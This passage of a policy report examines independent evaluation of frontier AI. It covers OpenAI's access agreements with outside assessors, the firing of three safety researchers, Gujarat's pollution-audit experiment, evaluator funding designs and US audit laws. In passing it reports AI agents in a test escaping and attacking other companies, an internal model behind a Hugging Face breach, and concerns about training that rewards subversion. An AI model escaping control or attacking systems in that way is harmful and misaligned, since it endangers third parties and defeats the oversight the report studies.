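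OpenAI can also refuse to supply information within the agreed scope if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo just because the information looks bad.

The protocols provide for a secure environment at OpenAI's offices. In the summer pilot, OpenAI's staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. These measures are a sensible way to protect a model's weights, but they may also let the developer see what an evaluator looks at, which matters if the evaluator is searching for something the developer would prefer to hide. For a similar reason, the European Commission can have a developer disable its logging of the Commission's tests.

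The agreements also limit whom the assessors can talk to. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, and Apollo can suggest others. If someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessors' teams.

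Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo has independent evidence for the same fact. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, since an engineer may be wrong about another team's work. It also means Apollo needs OpenAI's cooperation whenever an employee's account is the only evidence.

OpenAI's protocols include a procedure for resolving disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A dispute procedure protects an assessor best if an outsider makes the final decision, as the arbitrator would under the scheme Kalkar and colleagues propose. Cooling-off periods, like the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose, work better if they apply to moves in both directions.

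METR refuses fees but still needs non-monetary support from OpenAI. OpenAI also supplies Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power for their tests.

### Whether OpenAI can veto findings

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October argue that these rules make it easy for the company to hide things. Apollo's terms, however, do not let OpenAI veto every finding it dislikes.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It will also list the questions it couldn't answer.

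So Apollo could report that training had rewarded subversion even if OpenAI removed every example. Readers would have to trust Apollo, but they would know its conclusion and that OpenAI had withheld the evidence. OpenAI could legally have blocked such a conclusion in METR's reports on Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Apollo's terms are also better than those of the summer pilot. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations, and Apollo seems to have obtained it.

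OpenAI is not allowed to remove findings because they are unfavourable, but it can usually find another reason to object to an embarrassing detail, since nearly everything an assessor sees inside the company is confidential. A fair dispute procedure would help, because someone has to decide whether a detail is really a trade secret.

The rule on conversations with staff comes closer to a veto. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can report the gap. If the relevant records are outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI may decline, in which case Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, so readers would learn that something was missing but not that it was a week of monitoring.

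Transluce accepted a stricter limit. It can't publicly share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, regardless of what it finds. Outsiders know least about these models, and an internal model was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI therefore has no general veto over Apollo's conclusions, but it has considerable control over the evidence Apollo can see and publish. It also places a blanket restriction on one category of Transluce's results. OpenAI agreed different terms with each of the four assessors, so Apollo's protections do not necessarily apply to the other three.

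### The pledge compared with the agreements

| Amodei's proposal, which Altman promised to match | OpenAI's agreements of 16 November |
|---|---|
| Ongoing access | Fixed periods, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Access like an employee's | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, selected for each study |
| Checks that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments | Not the subject of any of the four studies |
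| Reports on incidents | No general role in reporting incidents |
| Assessments of alignment | The main subject of the work |

The pledge and the agreements differ most on whether anyone checks the company's own conduct. The four assessors will mostly study models, training and tests. An employee-like evaluator could also check whether managers followed the company's safety rules, for instance when on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue in June. Transluce's second stage would partly cover this by looking at release decisions, but OpenAI and Transluce have so far only said they intend to carry it out.

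METR had asked for something broader in an October proposal for alignment assessments, which was separate from its earlier plan for investigating incidents. The proposal described a wide survey of how a developer's AI agents misbehave, to understand the worst outcomes they could plausibly cause. METR also wanted to analyse incidents inside the company, and used the Hugging Face breach as its example.

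METR thought evaluators experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include the training code and the company's tools for simulating situations. They could then change a feature of the training or the simulated environment and see whether the bad behaviour disappeared. Evaluators who have only records can often establish what a model did, but have more trouble finding out why.

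In November METR got access to a single training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the proposal. The largest run is a reasonable place to start, since it probably involves one of OpenAI's most capable models, but a clean result would leave the company's other models unexamined. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the scope extremely narrow, but described the four agreements as reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

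Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". If she is right about the access, METR could have less contact with staff in the new assessment than it had in August, when it spoke with nine OpenAI researchers for its review of the Hugging Face breach.

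Von Arx also objects that assessors have no access to Slack, which OpenAI's employees use to message each other. Messages can show what people knew at the time, whereas a formal document often records what they later agreed to say. If staff ignored a warning, their messages would probably be the best evidence of why. But messages also contain personal matters and secrets unrelated to safety, so a company has fair reasons not to show assessors all of them. OpenAI could let assessors search selected channels in a supervised room.

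OpenAI disputes that the programme is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request statements about things they learn informally.

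These replies answer some of the criticism. The access is deeper than almost anything outside evaluators had before, and Apollo and Transluce will both have more than the 20 business days that AEF-1 says evaluators often need. But a lack of industry standards does not excuse OpenAI from a standard Altman himself set. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which promises less than employee-like access.

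Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. It has an interest in saying so, because it wants the pilot to succeed and lead to more work. But the pilot's terms support at least part of the claim, because they are specific, they include a right to explain what OpenAI withheld, and other evaluators can now ask for the same. If the follow-up agreements in 2027 are no broader, it will be hard to defend calling the pilot a first step.

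### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the beginning of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with the assessors, it dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during their review of the Hugging Face breach. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, relaying the Wall Street Journal's original story, reports that OpenAI accused the three of handling sensitive information outside approved procedures, including by passing material to an outside AI safety organisation.

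Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. According to his post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and he received nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

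Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers wrote in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and board members on 8 October that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators.

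OpenAI answered the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found clear policy violations and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and wrote that the company forgives good-faith mistakes. They also wrote that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations and that it was finalising contracts with assessors.

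Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI has an ordinary reason not to discuss individual employees in public, but without details, outsiders can't check whether the breach was serious. The researchers give more specific accounts, but they have an interest in the outcome and may not know everything the investigation found. Both sides could also be partly right, since someone can raise legitimate concerns and still break a confidentiality rule.

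OpenAI disputed the researchers' account of why it had dismissed them, but the dismissals can discourage employees from speaking to evaluators whichever account is correct. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to talk and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

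Balesni also says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access. All three dismissed researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from that promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

Approved lists could make conversations safer for the employees on them, who know they have permission to talk. The lists offer much less protection to someone who isn't on them and wants to report a problem. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person, so it can't promise confidentiality.

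Attestation creates a similar risk even for people on the list. To request an attestation, Apollo must tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and if only a few people knew the fact, OpenAI might guess who had mentioned it. OpenAI could reduce this risk by stating in writing what employees may tell assessors and promising not to try to identify sources or to punish employees who follow those rules. It could also let an assessor receive reports in confidence and look for independent evidence before asking OpenAI for a statement.

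## Who pays the evaluator, and what an experiment in India found

Anthropic chose Accenture to evaluate its models and pays for the work itself. Most audited companies hire their auditors this way, although it gives the auditor a reason to please the company. An auditor that writes a harsh report may lose its next contract, and a company that expects a harsh report can look for a more lenient auditor. Kalkar and colleagues point to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another.

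Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. According to Tech Policy Press, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client, and Enron's collapse in the early 2000s wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

In 2002 the US Congress put the auditors of listed companies under a new overseer and restricted the other services they could sell to clients, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues wrote that they knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor. They created such a market in the Indian state of Gujarat.

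### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules already had some safeguards, such as barring a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and letting the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing one properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping measurements.

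The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The economists chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study.
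- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The economists could then compare how honest auditors were under each system.

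Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close to the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced that share to about 5%.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the same auditors reporting more honestly when their terms of work changed, not from attracting better auditors.

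About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that helped run the study, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants together. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

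The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed a plant's behaviour mainly when the plant risked a severe penalty.

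### Which part of the system worked

The economists introduced the changes together and had too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment cannot show whether payment from a central pool would work by itself.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and still invent the readings, or pass some of the money back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, checks would be a weak deterrent, because a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

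Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. When it began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. The economists did not randomise this change, so something else at the same time could have caused the rise.

Gujarat adopted parts of the new system statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said the auditors' work would also be double-checked. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, found that officials were only reading the reports and nobody was repeating measurements on site. A former official said the regulator had adopted the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. The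 experiment's results may not apply to this reduced version, which it did not test.

Two other Indian states considered similar reforms, but neither had changed its rules as of 2019. In 2025 India issued national rules that also assign environmental auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that Indian auditing still needs pooled fees and repeat audits.

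### Whether the system would work for AI

The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment as the auditor. If their readings repeatedly differed by a lot, the auditor was probably careless or dishonest. A large difference between two AI evaluations is much weaker evidence of either. For example, a second team evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol could honestly have scored the model's cheating differently from METR and reported a time horizon many times longer.

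Scores can also differ by chance. Suppose two teams test a model on the same 100 tasks in exactly the same way, and the model has a 50% chance of completing each one. Their scores will differ by ten percentage points or more about 18% of the time. A fund that cut an evaluator's pay over a gap of that size would often be penalizing it for bad luck.

Paying for accuracy would be especially hard to copy. Evaluators who earned more for agreeing with a checker would have a reason to use the checker's methods and to avoid looking for dangers those methods miss. This would make the shared outlook that worries Bogen and her colleagues even more common. Paying for each problem found would encourage false alarms, and Kalkar and colleagues rule it out.

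Some repeat checks are still possible. A second team could rescore a random fifth of the transcripts and confirm that the evaluator ran the tests it described on the version it named. The developer would have to keep that version available. These checks would deter evaluators from inventing results, which was the main problem in Gujarat. But critics of AI evaluators worry more about lenient tests and questions that nobody asks, which rescoring would not reveal. Random assignment and central payment would help more with these problems, because they reduce the evaluator's motive to be lenient.

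Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year 42 firms worked on the plants in the study, and more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed. The colleges that repeated the readings never audited this class of plant, so they were not checking their competitors. There are only a few dozen AI evaluators worldwide, and perhaps only two or three could do a particular biology or sabotage test. After excluding those with a conflict of interest, a fund might have one candidate left and nobody to check its work.

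Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, so assigning a new one for every model would waste effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor has to learn how a complicated client works. Longer assignments seem sensible for AI, though they also give the two sides more time to become friendly.

The law required the plants in Gujarat to have an audit, and the regulator could shut them down. Even so, about 30% filed no report in a given year. Most AI developers can decline an outside evaluation without penalty, so even a fund that paid evaluators well could have no model for them to test.

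### Two designs for a pooled fund

In a July 2025 article for Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a voluntary fund to which each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The contribution would rise with spending, so a company that spent $200 billion would pay $100 million.

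Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, bring the first members together and provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating evaluators who work with only one developer, and giving evaluators a protected way to report attempts to interfere with their work.

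This fund could start quickly because it needs no new law. But developers would provide nearly all the money, and their industry body would help set up the fund. If evaluators published something damaging about a company, that company could stop contributing.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay. A fund administrator would collect the fees in advance, on a sliding scale based on the expected work, including how complex the assessment is and any major changes to a model. The administrator would be part of the body that designates IVOs but have its own governance, in which neither companies nor IVOs could take part. A public authority would approve its budget and fees. One precedent is the American drug regulator, which charges pharmaceutical companies for reviewing their products.

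IVOs would bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject bids with inadequate methods, security, expertise or staffing, then compare the costs of the rest. If several IVOs qualified, they could take turns or compete. The company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not choose its own evaluator. Payment would depend on reaching milestones, such as finishing data collection and submitting the final report, and not on the findings.

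The fund would also keep a protected reserve for repeating tests, responding to incidents and settling disputes about findings. For example, a developer might claim that an IVO found a dangerous ability only because it set up the model wrongly. The administrator could then use the reserve to hire a panel of IVOs that had no part in the original test to examine the claim or repeat the test. Neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original evaluator could veto this. A panel would be particularly useful in AI, where disagreements are often about method and repeating the test once cannot settle them.

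The engineers in Gujarat chose which readings to check at random, so an auditor had to expect a check at any time. The reserve, by contrast, would pay for new tests only when specific evidence or risks justified them. The designation body would separately review some evaluations at random, and could order an IVO to redo unsupported work at the IVO's own expense. The reserve could probably deter poor work better if it also paid to repeat a few tests that nobody had disputed.

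Another difference is that IVOs would bid for work and might cut staff time to offer a lower price, while auditors in Gujarat received a flat fee that covered the cost of an audit. The committee's minimum requirements should limit this, and so should a rule that counts past quality in later awards. The proposal also includes grants for training and new evaluators, which would gradually ease the shortage. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions their plan needs do not exist yet.

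### Who can stop the money

| Source of money | Who selects the evaluator | Who can withdraw the money |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The developer | The developer |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Each developer, for its own share |
| Mandatory pooled fund | The fund's committee | The legislature, by changing the law |
| Philanthropy | Usually the developer, by granting access | The donor, usually when a grant ends |
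| State budget | The government | The government or legislature |

A developer has the most power over an evaluator when it pays the evaluator directly, because the developer can then end both the evaluator's income and its access. In a voluntary fund with five equal contributors, one angry developer could withdraw only a fifth of the money. But it would probably also refuse further evaluations, and the other contributors might do the same.

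An intermediate option is a trust like the one that funds Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it first put into the trust, but the board needs further payments from Meta to continue. A trust therefore protects an evaluator against sudden retaliation better than against a slow loss of support.

Philanthropy lets METR refuse payment from developers. Donors have less interest than developers in a favourable result, though they may have strong views on which risks matter. Evaluators also can't count on their support from year to year. State funding avoids both problems but depends on politics, as the gap between the British and American institutes' budgets shows. A mandatory fund is the hardest for an individual developer to threaten, which is a good reason to prefer it. Developers could still lobby the legislature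 to weaken it.

None of these funding sources guarantees access to a model, so a well-funded evaluator would still need something like the arbitrator that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Evaluators who take a developer's money often promise to disclose it. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is a useful case for judging how much that helps. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, introduced it in November 2024 with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public on 20 December, the day the company announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Earlier models had solved less than 2%.

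Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see nearly all the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the launch in November but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians did not know who was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Fortune (2025) reports that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised after a contractor complained publicly.

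In April 2025 Epoch published its own test of OpenAI's released o3 model. The model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed, as Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. The gap does not prove that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* attributes the higher score to a version that used more computing power than the released one. Epoch also published the lower figure, which is some evidence that the funding had not bought its silence.

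Disclosure let readers treat OpenAI's score more cautiously, and Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. But the disclosure came too late for the mathematicians who had already written problems and might have refused if they had known. It also didn't remove OpenAI's advantage over competitors who could not see the problems. In 2026 Epoch still said on its benchmark page that OpenAI had exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

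Epoch's more useful remedy was to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems. If a model did far better on the other problems, readers would have reason to suspect that it had learned their answers. But 50 problems are too few to reveal a small advantage. A model that solved 12 of them would score 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 37%.

The contract also limits repeat checks. Epoch can test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. A second team therefore cannot repeat the full test unless OpenAI agrees, even though it is now public who paid for it. Epoch had approached several possible funders before it accepted OpenAI's money. The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would give grants for shared test methods and make the results available to everyone on equal terms, so an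 institute in Epoch's position would not have to give one developer ownership of the test.

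## American laws on independent auditors of AI

Some AI audits are required by law, as pollution audits are in Gujarat. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

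### New York City's audits of hiring tools

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that has no such tool from one that ignores the law, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The ratio compares how often a tool selects one group with how often it selects the most successful group, and a figure below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination.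 Employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants seldom know that software has assessed them. The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

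### Illinois: a yearly audit for the largest developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York, which require large developers to publish safety plans but not to hire an auditor.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the duty to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These thresholds leave companies much less room to decide that they are exempt than New York's employers have.

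From January 2028, each of these companies must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety planning and disclosure. The central rule requires the company to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or evades control.

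The company therefore writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. The Act lists ten subjects for the framework, including the internal use of models, but the company sets its own thresholds and safeguards. If the company promises in its framework to run its safety filter on its engineers' copy of a model, the auditor should check that it does. If the company leaves this out of the framework, it could probably pass the audit without the filter. The Act does not require the auditor to test any model.

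Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the findings. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, a major customer of Anthropic, could audit the company.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, but no public body confirms this. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), few candidates are likely to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

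The auditor has a legal right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the Act. METR has had to negotiate for such access. The company can still require the auditor to read everything on the company's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

A company may not punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but this protection does not extend to reports made to auditors. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, an employee there might reasonably feel safer writing to the attorney general than answering an auditor's questions frankly.

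Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact trade secrets and details that affect security, but must describe and justify what it removes as far as it safely can. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, so officials may at first see only what the public sees.

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3%. At the earlier figure of $250,000 a year per specialist, $1 million would pay four auditors for a year, so a thorough audit could cost more than the first fine for skipping one, and bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine does.

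Companies may also treat the audit as paperwork. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent tests done for show. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the station that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it. Illinois law sets a clear duty and names an enforcer, which is more than New York's applicants could rely on, but the duty demands no more than each company's framework does.

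### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

In September 2026 California enacted two laws that regulate auditors but do not require audits. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO). The agency must consider whether applicants can assess AI risks, have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and reach conclusions independently of the company they assess. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO charge that company market rates if the fee does not depend on the result.

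The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status. It has to consider false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Such conduct could probably include running a test from which AI agents escaped and attacked other companies.

SB 813 expressly does not require developers to use an independent verification organization (IVO). It gives IVOs no right of access to models or records, and sets no penalties for developers. Each IVO must send the state a yearly report on its methods and any changes to its funding or governance, but does not have to publish its findings about individual companies.

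The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. SB 813 uses this term for an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an ordinary test of what a model can do might not count.

According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must decline an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. During an audit, they may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company. Earlier drafts also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final version lets them apply as soon as the audit ends.

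Members of the public can report misconduct by auditors. The agency can then investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals CAISI's annual budget, though auditors' fees should cover part of the cost.

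California's criteria could help Illinois, because an auditor could offer its status as an IVO as evidence of competence. But California has until January 2028 to finish its criteria, which is when the audit duty in Illinois begins, so the first Illinois audits may start before California has designated any IVOs.

Governor Gavin Newsom also appointed a group of experts, who were due to report in November 2026. Jefferson Public Radio reports that he asked them whether California should require the most advanced developers to embed evaluators, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Such a requirement would make the September pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI legally binding in California, where both companies have their headquarters.

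### Connecticut and the other states

Connecticut's HB 5222, enacted in May 2026, lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs for a pilot. Participation is voluntary. The IVOs will assess AI systems against standards that the state sets, and companies whose systems pass can use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits. The Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy will evaluate the pilot and make recommendations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

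The department can supervise five organisations closely, and the pilot may provide the first good evidence of whether companies will volunteer. But the companies most confident of passing are the most likely to take part, so a high pass rate would be weak evidence about other companies.

Demand is uncertain too. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a workshop in February 2026, reports that companies did not yet want much independent assurance and that venture investors were hesitant. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. A certificate that investors trusted could therefore be valuable,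 but companies have little reason to pay for one until investors can recognise a good certificate.

The table uses the survey of American legislation by Kalkar and colleagues, which gives the position in October 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Audits required | Who approves auditors | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Yearly, for large frontier developers | Nobody | Catastrophic |
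| California SB 813 | Enacted | None | Government Operations Agency | AI risks in general |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | None | Government Operations Agency, through a register | Not specified |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted | None | Department of Consumer Protection | Set by the state |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | None, as it only orders a study of IVOs | Nobody | None |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced | None | Attorney general | Chosen by each IVO |
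| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Twice a year, for frontier models | CAISI | Catastrophic |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced | Twice a year, for very large frontier developers | Department of Commerce | Catastrophic |

### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

The two federal proposals would each require audits and license the auditors, combining what Illinois and California have done separately. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, has support from both parties. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, backs the bill and that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote in September. As of October, the bill had not passed, and the Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft.

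Audits every six months would suit how quickly models change, but would need roughly twice as many auditors as yearly audits. Both proposals also rely on CAISI, despite its small budget and changes of leadership. CAISI would license IVOs under the draft and develop evaluation standards under the bill.

The Great American AI Act would override some state laws on AI. A single national rule would spare developers duplicate audits, but it could also replace a state requirement with a weaker one. To avoid duplication, Illinois lets companies follow a designated federal law or guidance document instead of its own rules, but only if that law or document requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's.

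The White House Accord on Super Intelligence probably would not qualify. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

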